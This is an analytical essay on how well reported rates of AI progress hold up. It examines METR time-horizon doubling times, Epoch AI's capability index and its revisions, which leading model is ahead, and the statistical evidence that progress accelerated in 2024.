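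The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but this is a much weaker test than it seems. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so both versions of the trend use the same old estimates for them. Horizons also doubled more than 12 times between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so an extra 0.3 doublings at the end has little effect on the doubling time. The GPT-4 versions are closer to the middle of the period, so their lower estimates mostly make the trend less straight instead of changing its slope. METR did find that a straight line fits the new points slightly less well.

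GPT-2's horizon might not have moved much anyway, because it depends on the single-step tasks and METR added only longer ones. If GPT-2's horizon had fallen by 0.9 doublings, as the horizons of the GPT-4 versions did on average, the doubling time between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5 would have shortened by about 7%, from 196 days to about 183.

Replacing tasks had a larger effect than some changes to the analysis. ErnestScribbler tried different ways of treating human completion times, and each changed doubling times by less than 10%.

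The January figures were also calculated with a penalty that METR (2026) removed from its curve fits in March. METR had used the penalty with both suites, so it probably explains little of the difference between their trends. But it lowered weak models' horizons and raised strong models', which made both trends too steep. If removing it lowered the newest model's horizon by 20% and left GPT-4's unchanged, a doubling time of 131 days would become roughly 137 days.

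Kinniment and colleagues updated the trend again in November 2026. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, from that update. Because the tasks had changed again, the difference between this figure and the earlier 131 or 89 days is not by itself evidence that the pace changed.

### Are the two results consistent?

METR points out that its new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 lies within the old interval, but at 131 days it is only just above the interval's lower end of 129. The old estimate of 165 days lies outside the new interval, which ends at 161.

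METR acknowledges that neither comparison is quite the right test. Its bootstrap estimates how much the result might vary if every task were drawn anew, but the two suites share most of their tasks. Any luck in the choice of shared tasks affects both results and partly cancels when they are compared, so the results should differ less than those from two unrelated suites would.

A rough calculation shows how much smaller. For a simple average over tasks, the standard error of the difference is

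$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}-\frac{2m}{n_1 n_2}}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation between tasks, *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the suites (170 and 228), and *m* is the number of tasks they share. The old interval implies a standard error of about 0.13 for the natural logarithm of the doubling time. The estimate moved by 0.23 on the same scale.

| Tasks counted as shared | Standard error of the difference | Observed change in standard errors |
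|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 1.4 |
| The 102 unchanged tasks | 0.12 | 2.0 |
| All 155 tasks that METR kept | 0.08 | 3.0 |

For two unrelated suites, a change this large would be unremarkable. For two suites with this much overlap, it lies somewhere between borderline and surprising. (The formula treats the trend as a simple average and ignores task families. The change of software and models could also have contributed to the difference.)

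METR says that individual models' new horizons generally fall within their old intervals, and six of the seven do. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is below its old lower limit of 4.0 minutes.

METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. Kwa had already written that the distribution the suite's tasks were drawn from was not very well defined. METR mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but might be able to do in a year or two, so the kind of task it adds is likely to change as models improve.

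The bootstrap cannot detect a change of this kind, so the old and new doubling times are better read as results for two overlapping but different sets of software tasks. METR considers the new suite an improvement, which is a good reason to prefer 131 days, but the gap between 131 and 165 days is part of the uncertainty in any estimate for software work in general.

### How much of the change came from the software?

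To check the effect of the new software, METR ran five models on the old tasks and three of them on the new tasks, each with both Vivaria and Inspect. The table gives the resulting horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
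| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

Replacing the tasks changed o3's horizon more than changing the software did. The new tasks raised it by 23% with Vivaria and by 53% with Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed with any combination of tasks and software.

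GPT-4o is less clear. On the old tasks, the new software alone reduced its horizon by 35%. With the old software, the new tasks alone had about the same effect. Together they reduced it by a little under half, so the two effects don't simply add up. (METR rounded the horizons on the new tasks to whole minutes, which matters for a model this weak.)

METR also compared success rates task by task. This is more sensitive than comparing the intervals for the horizons because both programs ran the same tasks, which cancels differences in task difficulty. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. Only three tasks had a significant difference, and METR found no systematic pattern among the outliers. The software therefore seems to have affected particular models more than particular tasks.

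METR concludes that switching software from Vivaria to Inspect caused a relatively small share of the changes in horizons. That is reasonable for the newer models but less certain for the GPT-4 generation. On the old tasks, the five changes in horizon between Vivaria and Inspect have a standard deviation of 0.39 doublings, more than half the 0.65 for the whole move to the new suite. Some of the 0.39 must be due to chance, since each comparison also involved new attempts.

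The March 2023 version of GPT-4 provides the best evidence that the tasks mattered. METR ran it on the new tasks with the older software, Vivaria, so the new software, Inspect, cannot explain the 35% decline in its horizon. Inspect could explain part of the larger decline for the November 2023 version, which METR ran with it. If Inspect lowered that model's horizon as much as it lowered GPT-4o's on the old tasks, it caused about half of the decline. In that case, the newer models would still have gained about 0.9 doublings relative to GPT-4, compared with the original 1.2.

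### Why GPT-4's horizon moves so easily

Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which makes the 50% point hard to locate and may help explain why the estimates for GPT-4 fell so far.

If a new set of tasks lowered a model's success rate at its old horizon from 50% to 41%, the horizon would fall by about 35% with a slope of 0.86, a typical value in METR's original paper. A flatter slope of 0.4 would make the drop 60%.

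Tasks of other lengths can also affect GPT-4's horizon, because METR fits one curve to the whole suite. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's general ability across all the tasks, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates did. METR's figure for GPT-4 may therefore be a better measure of the model's general ability on the suite than of the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

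The time horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, the largest of the seven changes on METR's logarithmic scale. Because of the flat stretch, this drop may correspond to only a small difference in the share of tasks the model can do.

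## How well do the reported rates of AI progress hold up?

No plausible linking error is large enough to overturn the claim that AI capability has grown a great deal since 2023. The speed of that growth is less certain, and Epoch AI's figure of 14 ECI points a year since September 2024 could be several points too high or too low. Claims that one leading model is ahead of another are the weakest, because they often depend on gaps no larger than Epoch AI's later revisions to the same models' scores.

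### Growth since GPT-4

In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the frontier rose from 126 points for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Their 90% intervals are 29 points apart, about one and a half times the distance between the two anchor models. On a benchmark with the difficulty and slope of ARC-AGI, GPT-4's expected score would be 2% and Claude Fable 5's 97%.

A link shift between those dates would change the total growth by the same amount. A shift of 3 points would turn a gain of 36 points into 33 or 39, and only a shift of about 36 points could remove the gain.

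GPT-4's score is slightly uncertain. Globaia, a website that reuses Epoch AI's data, puts the frontier at 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and at 174 now. Epoch AI's September data puts GPT-4's March version at 126.2 and its June version at 121.9. Globaia may have used the June version, or a later refit may have lowered the March version's score by four points. The total gain is 48 points in the first case and 52 in the second, a difference too small to matter to anyone's view of AI progress.

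Some evidence of growth contains no linking error because researchers gave models the same test at the start and end of the period. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results on SpireClimb, a benchmark in which models play the strategy video game Slay the Spire. In six months, the best models went from hardly ever winning to winning more than 90% of their games at the basic difficulty level. Models know a lot about the game, which came out nearly a decade ago, but the best ones also did reasonably well on the sequel, which came out this year. The six-month comparison covers only one game.

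Models can also make large gains on benchmarks and still fall short of a practical standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for employees, including the two that now top the ECI. This result describes how good the models are today and is compatible with very fast growth.

### How a link shift changes a slope

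A rate is more fragile than a total. Suppose frontier models come out evenly over *T* years, and something raises all the scores in the second half by *d* points without any change in capability. For a straight line fitted by least squares, the slope changes by

$$\Delta\beta = \frac{d\int_{T/2}^{T}\left(t-\frac{T}{2}\right)dt}{\int_{0}^{T}\left(t-\frac{T}{2}\right)^2dt} = \frac{d\,T^2/8}{T^3/12} = \frac{1.5\,d}{T}$$

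A shift of 3 points midway through two years of data therefore adds 2.25 points a year. A 3-point shift is realistic because Ho and colleagues estimated that models have roughly that advantage on benchmarks that leading developers report, although they could not distinguish it from chance with their data.

The slope changes by more than *d*/*T*, or 1.5 points a year, because the fitted line tilts to follow the step. If the same 3 points built up steadily over the two years, the change would be only 1.5. The timing of a step matters too. If it comes after a fraction *q* of the period, the change is

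$$\Delta\beta = \frac{6q(1-q)\,d}{T}$$

The effect is largest when the step falls at the midpoint of the period. A step 90% of the way through would add only 0.8 points a year in the example, because few models come after it.

Adding more models doesn't reduce the linking error. The table below assumes two years of data, a 3-point step halfway through, and models that typically lie 1.2 points from the trend line.

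| Number of frontier models | Standard error from scatter | Error from the step |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

With 1,000 models, the estimated slope would be very precise but still wrong. A longer period reduces the error because *T* is in the denominator. The same step in the middle of six years would add 0.75 points a year to the estimated slope.

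### Fourteen points a year

Epoch AI fitted its September trend to 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5. Each had the highest score of any reasoning model when it came out. The slope is 14.2 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

The numerical rate depends on the choice of anchors, which is why Epoch AI calls absolute slope values "meaningless". In terms of models, a rate of 14 points a year means the frontier covers about 70% of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 each year. An error in the estimate of that distance would rescale the rate. If the estimate were 10% too short, correcting it would lower the rate to about 13 points a year.

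The width of Epoch AI's 90% interval on the rate can be worked out from its prediction band, which combines the disagreement among the 500 refitted lines with the scatter of models around each line. The band is 6.06 points wide in June 2025, near the middle of the data, and 10.14 points wide at the start of 2027. The formula for the band adds the same scatter at every date, so the extra width must come from disagreement about the slope. If the distributions are roughly normal, squared widths add, and the interval on the slope has a width of

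$$\frac{\sqrt{10.14^2 - 6.06^2}}{1.54\text{ years}} \approx 5.3 \text{ points a year}$$

The middle of the band rises by about 14.9 points a year, slightly faster than the central trend, so the interval runs from roughly 12 to 17.5.

Most of that uncertainty comes from error in the scores. An ordinary line fitted to the 13 central estimates, which ignores that error, has a 90% interval of 13.1 to 15.3 for its slope. The slope doesn't depend much on any single model. Leaving out any one of the 13 gives a rate between 13.8 and 14.6.

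An error shared across models would have a larger effect. If every model from GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) onwards scored 3 points too high, the true rate would be 11.7. The bootstrap accounts for this error only partly, and only if its draws sometimes omit the benchmarks that cause it.

Epoch AI's earlier rates look similar. Ho and colleagues estimated progress at about 0.6 raw units a year, which is 13 or 14 ECI points. They compared a year's progress to the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and those two models were 12.4 points apart in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gave about 15 points a year from April 2024 onwards, and slower growth before then.

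However, these analyses share many models and benchmarks, so an error in linking them would affect every analysis. The analyses also cover different periods. A straight line through the September scores of the record-setting models from April 2024 to November 2025 rises by 16 points a year, because it includes the jump from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1. The same scores can therefore give a rate of 14 or 16 points a year, depending on the period chosen.

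METR's results provide a partly separate check. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly the 131 days that METR's January 2026 suite gives for the period since 2023. The match is partly luck, because the ratio dates from when METR still used its old suite, which gave a doubling time of 165 days.

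### How far refits move the same model

Old scores can change each time Epoch AI updates the ECI, and archived scores show by how much. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, listed several from May 2026. The Gemini 3 Pro score comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the first scores for the last two models come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI published all of these scores before it changed its method.

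| Model | Earlier score | Later score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 (September) | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 157 (May) | 154.6 (September) | −2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156 (May) | 155.9 (September) | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158 (May) | 158.7 (September) | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 (May) | 161.7 (September) | +2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 166 (October) | +2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 169 (October) | +3 |

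The typical (root-mean-square) revision is about 2 points, or seven weeks of progress at the reported rate. This estimate is rough because it comes from only seven models and some of the scores are rounded.

GPT-5.5 Pro's September score was above its May interval, which ran from about 155 to 161. Gemini 3 Pro's new score stayed inside its old interval. An interval can be a sound summary of the data at the time and still miss a later score, because a bootstrap can resample only the benchmarks Epoch AI already has. The ECI used 37 benchmarks in May, according to Tech Jack Solutions, and Epoch AI now lists 59.

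That list includes old and new versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks. This is the cautious way to handle a revised test, because the fit can then estimate each version's difficulty from the scores of models tested on it, instead of assuming that both are equally hard.

Revisions don't put a step into a trend as long as all the scores come from the same release, but they do suggest how large an undetected shift might be. If such a shift has a standard deviation of 2 points and falls in October 2025, as in the example with GPT-5 Pro, it contributes a standard error of about 1.7 points a year to the slope. Combining this with the scatter and the interval from the refits gives a 90% interval of roughly 10 to 18 points a year. That is probably too wide, since the refits already include some of this error and many revisions affect only one model. But it is a fairer guide than 13.1 to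 15.3, and its lower end matches the benchmark-subset test's range of about 10 to 15.

So "more than 10 points a year" is well supported. The data cannot tell 14 from 12 or 16.

### Did the forecast survive Claude Fable 5.2?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that its ECI was 174, five points above the previous record and higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted.

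The September trend line was at 167.9 on that date, with a 90% prediction band from 164.4 to 173.9. Because the model's score of 174 is rounded, it could be just inside or just outside the band. The trend line would reach 174 in April 2027, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend.

But the September band and the score come from different methods. The band came from the old bootstrap and data up to September 1. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the switch to the Bayesian model to November 4, five days before the release. Comparing the band with the score is therefore subject to linking error, as is comparing PISA scores from 2012 and 2015.

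The switch in method itself seems to have had little effect on scores at the top of the scale. Bogaart and colleagues report that it moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 under the old method on October 23 and 169 under the new one on November 11.

The earlier refits may have mattered more. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 points in the September data and 162 in Lee's analysis. By late October, Claude Fable 5.1 had then risen from 164 to 166, and GPT-6 Astra from 166 to 169. If these increases reflect a general rise of about 3 points at the top of the scale, Claude Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the September scale, which is above the trend line but well inside the band. If the increases came from new results for those models, Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 needs no correction and lies right at the edge of the band.

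The choice also affects the rate. Adding Claude Fable 5.2, at a score of 174, to the 13 models raises the slope from 14.2 to 15.6 points a year. At 171, the slope would be 14.9. Both slopes are within the interval that the September refits implied, so it would be premature to conclude that progress has sped up again. Bogaart and colleagues also caution that the score is just one data point.

Epoch AI could settle the matter by recalculating the September trend with the new method and new data, but without any model released after September 1. The resulting band would be on the same scale as the 174.

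GPT-6 Astra is an easier case. Epoch AI added it between the September analysis and October 23, and both of its scores, 166 and 169, are inside the band for every date in that period.

### Which leading model is ahead?

On September 1, four models were almost level:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
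| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

The first and last models are only 1.4 points apart, and each model's interval is about 6 points wide. But the overlap alone doesn't show that the models are tied, because models with similar scores share the anchors' errors.

Suppose the fit produces five equally likely sets of scores. In order, model A scores 165, 167, 169, 171 and 173, and model B scores 164, 166, 168, 170 and 172. Their intervals overlap almost completely, yet A is ahead in every set. If we ignore which set each score came from and compare every A score with every B score, A is ahead in only 15 of the 25 pairs, or 60%.

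The correct calculation subtracts the two scores within each draw and counts how often the difference is positive. In terms of standard errors,

$$\sigma_{A-B} = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. Two separate intervals give *σ_A* and *σ_B* but contain no information about *ρ*.

Epoch AI can now use its Bayesian model to estimate the probability that one AI model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

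The second figure shows how much the joint draws matter. In October, GPT-6 Astra was 3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. If that gap still held after the change of method, a 99% probability that Astra is ahead implies a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference. If the two models' errors were independent and each as large as Claude Fable 5's in September, the standard error would be 2.8 points and the probability only 86%. The errors would need a correlation of about 0.8 to reduce the standard error to 1.3 points.

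With a standard error of 1.3, a model needs a lead of about 2 points to have a 95% chance of being ahead. The gaps among the four September leaders are all smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is much larger, even if Fable 5.2's score is less precise than those of older models.

These probabilities assume the current mix of benchmarks, and different benchmarks can have different leaders. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but 3 points behind in software engineering (164 to 167). An index with more programming benchmarks could have reversed the order. The 99% is the probability, under Epoch AI's statistical model, that GPT-6 Astra is ahead on the capability that the current benchmarks measure. It also depends on how the model treats perfect scores, which are most common among the leaders and which Tim H found to affect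 the index.

New benchmarks can greatly change the measured gap between the same two models. GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 2 points in May to 7 points in September, so what had looked like a close race now looked like a clear lead.

People often convert such gaps into time, and the result then also depends on how fast frontier scores are rising. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's separate index for that field, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Those two models came out seven weeks apart, so an error of 2 points in GLM-5.3's score would change the estimated lag by only about three weeks. At the general index's average pace of 14 points a year, the same error would change it by more than seven weeks.

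## How strong is the evidence that AI progress sped up in 2024?

AI models have probably improved faster since 2024 than before, at least on the scales researchers use to measure them, but the size of the change is uncertain. Epoch AI first estimated that the pace had nearly doubled, from about 8 ECI points a year to about 15. Plausible errors in the oldest scores could reduce that to a factor of 1.5. A later study found acceleration in three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming.

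### Two slopes instead of one

A claim of growth depends on one slope, and a claim of acceleration depends on two. If *β₁* and *β₂* are the earlier and later slopes, *s₁* and *s₂* are their standard errors, and the errors are independent, the relative error of the ratio is

$$\frac{\text{SE}(R)}{R} \approx \sqrt{\left(\frac{s_1}{\beta_1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{s_2}{\beta_2}\right)^2}, \qquad R = \frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1}$$

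Suppose the slopes are 8 and 15 points a year, with standard errors of 2 and 1.5. Capability clearly grew in both periods, but the ratio of 1.9 has a relative error of 27%, so its 95% interval runs from about 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 3.2 (roughly a tripling of the rate).

The earlier slope causes most of that uncertainty, and it depends on the sparsest data. To measure it, Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021, but advised caution with any estimate from before 2023. The period from December 2021 to April 2024 is only 2.3 years long. If all the scores in its first half were 3 points too high, the earlier slope would be 1.9 points a year too low, and the true ratio would be 1.5. An error of about 11 points would remove the acceleration completely. That is a large error, but the interval for LLaMA-7B, from February 2023, extends 10 points below its estimate.

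Errors near the bend are worse, because they change the slopes on either side in opposite directions. For example, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a lower time horizon on METR's new tasks than on the old ones, which makes progress look slower before GPT-4 and faster after it. Based on only GPT-2, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling rate after GPT-4 was 1.2 times the rate before it on the old tasks, and 1.5 times on the new ones.

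### A detector with many false alarms

Epoch AI dated the acceleration to around April 2024, and found that METR's time horizons had grown 40% faster since October 2024. Ho and colleagues also found a break in the capability scores in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it, or about 8 and 16 ECI points. These two estimates of the break agree closely, but they come from largely the same benchmark data.

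Ho and colleagues also tested how reliable such a finding is. They simulated progress with, for example, 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores below 5% or above 95%. They then fitted their index to the remaining scores and drew two lines through the frontier models, placing the break where the fit was best. If the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor, they counted an acceleration as detected.

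With moderate noise, the method detected a real doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But when progress was steady, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. This false-positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise level and the period observed.

The search for the best break helps explain this, because a slope fitted to a few models from a short period can take almost any value. If models typically lie 1.2 points from the trend, a slope fitted to eight models spread over two years has a standard error of 0.6 points a year, while one fitted to four models spread over three months has a standard error of 6 points a year.

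An alarm from this method is therefore modest evidence. Suppose someone thinks an acceleration is as likely as not, and the method never misses a real one. An alarm should raise their probability from 50% to 72%, or to 88% with the lowest false-alarm rate and 65% with the highest. The method didn't strictly raise an alarm for 2024, because the ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the threshold of 2.

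The rate for the 2024 break may be at the better end of the range, since the data cover more than a year on each side of it. However, the simulated data were too clean in some ways, because models from every period could be tested on any benchmark and no error affected a whole generation of models at once. Ho and colleagues call their detector ad hoc and recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further study.

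The April 2024 date of the break is also slightly odd, because the first reasoning models came out five months later, in September. A sudden jump in scores would explain the gap. If progress sped up from 8 to 15 points a year and reasoning models also brought a one-off gain of 3 points, a method that forces the two trend lines to meet would put the break about five months before the jump. The April date would then be a product of the method, and nothing special would have happened that month.

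### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used forecasting to test whether progress sped up. A curve that includes a speed-up should predict the capabilities of later models better than a straight line does if the speed-up was real, and worse if the curve only fits noise.

The study used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, and five smooth curves that steepen at different rates. The mildest of these five is barely distinguishable from a line, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

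The forecasting test, a form of cross-validation, works as follows:

1. Fit every curve to the data up to a cutoff date. For the ECI, the first cutoff is June 2024.
2. Use each curve to predict the results of the next six months, and measure the typical error.
3. Add one more observation to the data and repeat.
4. Average the errors over all the cutoffs.

Epoch AI then checked whether the winning curve depended on a few data points. It removed one observation at a time, or a continuous tenth of the data in versions with daily values, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a set of best performers. With fewer than 20 observations, a curve needs to win only one trial, so rival curves can join the set easily. Epoch AI describes the check as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

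For the ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index, progress since 2023 was clearly faster than a single straight line would predict. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several of the steepening curves also forecast well, so the growth rate could not be estimated precisely. The conclusions were the same for four ways of choosing the data, including one that prevents frequent small releases from looking like fast progress.

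WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on this kind of work. If so, WeirdML is evidence that the acceleration was partly limited to skills developers had targeted. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could easily go undetected.

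### Does the later study answer the false alarms?

The study makes pure noise a poor explanation for the 2024 acceleration, because a chance bend of the kind that triggered a false alarm in the detector would be unlikely to improve forecasts, and even less likely to improve them on three measures. But the study doesn't give a false-alarm rate for its own procedure. Estimating one would require running the whole procedure on simulated steady progress.

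The forecasts are also not fully independent. A straight line that misses the jump to the first reasoning models misses it at every cutoff in the previous six months, so a single event can determine the results of several forecasting rounds. The distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models also relies on hindsight, because someone fitting curves in June 2024 would not have known to make it.

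The three measures also overlap. FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a set of mock competition problems contribute to both the mathematics index and the ECI. Epoch AI warns that AI progress may have sped up more in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, than in other work.

Errors shared by the early scores remain the largest gap in the evidence. Epoch AI extended the ECI series back to March 2022 by adding a single GPT-3.5 score from its earlier trend analysis. Removing one observation at a time can show whether the result depends on GPT-3.5, but not whether the scores for all models before 2024 are a few points too high. A forecasting test has the same limitation, because it assumes the scores are correct.

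### Which curve fits METR's data?

The forum post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that the time horizons cannot show what kind of growth is under way. Its author fitted a Bayesian IRT model to METR's task results from the January 2026 suite. Unlike METR's own model, it allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty:

$$b_j = \gamma + \delta \log t_j + \varepsilon_j$$

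Here *b_j* is the difficulty of task *j* for AI models, *t_j* is its human time, *γ* and *δ* set the average relationship between them, and *ε_j* is how much harder or easier the task is than others of its length. AI models' abilities follow one of four curves over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-curve. Because ability is measured on a logarithmic scale of human time, a straight line means exponential growth in time horizons.

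All four curves fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed by years. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% chance of success on tasks of two lengths, with 95% credible intervals.

| Curve | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
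| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |

The S-curve almost never gets that far. The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The author warns that all these intervals are too narrow because the model treats human times as exact.

Thomas Kwa replied that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When the author added the older models, the four curves still scored about equally, but the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a visible kink that no smooth curve followed well. The author had not fitted a line with a break, although one looked better by eye on METR's original graphs.

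That exchange limits what the post shows about 2024. The post's main data start roughly at the kink, so they mostly cover the period after the supposed acceleration. They leave open whether growth is still speeding up, which is a separate question from whether it sped up once. The post also compares curves by how well they predict results left out of the fit, apparently one at a time. This makes the curves hard to tell apart, because a model's other results already provide most of the information about its ability. Epoch AI's test, which leaves out future models, is a better guide to the shape of the trend.

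The post also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because unusually hard tasks reduce a model's success rate more than easy ones raise it. Kwa and a statistician who works with METR replied that METR's fitted curves already account for much of this variation, and the author withdrew part of the criticism. The issue has little effect on the evidence for acceleration, since it mostly changes all the horizons by the same factor.

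### Stretching the scale

Every result so far assumes that a point on the scale always represents the same amount of capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI justifies this. If *C* is true capability and the scale shows *S* = *g*(*C*), where *g* is any rising function, then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = g'(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}$$

The measured slope is the true speed of progress multiplied by how stretched the scale is at that level of capability. If the scale is twice as stretched at the top as at the bottom, steady progress appears to double in speed.

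If the best models in five successive years score 100, 108, 116, 131 and 146, progress appears to speed up from 8 points a year to 15. But if the scale above 116 is compressed so that the last two scores become 124 and 132, progress is a steady 8 points a year, and every model keeps its rank. Any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order will still show growth, but it may not show acceleration.

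Estimates of linking error don't capture errors in the spacing of the capability scale, because a bootstrap over benchmarks uses the same S-shaped curve in every draw, and that curve determines the spacing. For example, the curve implies that going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. The ECI assumes the same curve shape for every benchmark, apart from differences in slope.

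How large a gain in time horizon looks depends heavily on the scale. The horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 with Claude Opus 4.6, which in hours was more than all earlier progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it was a little over one doubling out of more than 13 since GPT-2. The logarithmic scale may itself be uneven. On Nguyen and Fithian's scale, which has a flat stretch around GPT-4's level, progress in 2023 and early 2024 would look slower, and the later acceleration sharper.

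Differences in skill among the people who timed the tasks could also distort the scale. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have used stronger experts for the harder tasks. The times for the longest tasks would then be too short, which would make recent progress look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

Lewis adds that the ECI and time horizons may not corroborate each other, because benchmarks and models develop in response to each other. If both measures moved towards mathematics and programming as developers concentrated on those fields, the 2024 acceleration in both could be an artefact of that shift.

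Lewis accepts that other curves would leave the broad picture much the same. For example, a model's ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with its simple rank. That is reassuring about growth but is weak evidence for or against acceleration. Even the two versions of the five scores above have a correlation of 0.99, although progress nearly doubles in speed in one and is steady in the other.

A better reply is to compare developers. If the scale is stretched at a certain level of capability, every developer's trend should speed up when its models reach that level. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this did not happen. The 2024 break appears in the ECI scores of OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's. Those did not break from their trend until late 2025, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 130 in June 2024, close to the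 level at which the overall trend bent.

An uneven scale therefore cannot fully explain the acceleration. But the comparison uses few models and noisy scores, and it does not rule out that newer benchmarks particularly suited OpenAI's reasoning models. It also changes how to interpret the acceleration, because OpenAI sped up and took the lead, so for a while the industry's trend was largely OpenAI's.

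### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic measures acceleration with its internal version of the ECI, sometimes called AECI, which shares few scores with the public data. It fits one line to its record-setting models before a chosen break and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported this ratio for Claude Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The pace of 67.4 covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so an error of 1 point in either model's score changes the slope between them by 6 points a year.

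The estimate of the earlier slope also changed, perhaps because Anthropic had used a different set of models. Nine days later, it gave 13.6 points a year for a line that also ended at Opus 4.6. Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, was only 1 point above that line, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 didn't set a record, so it didn't affect the ratio.

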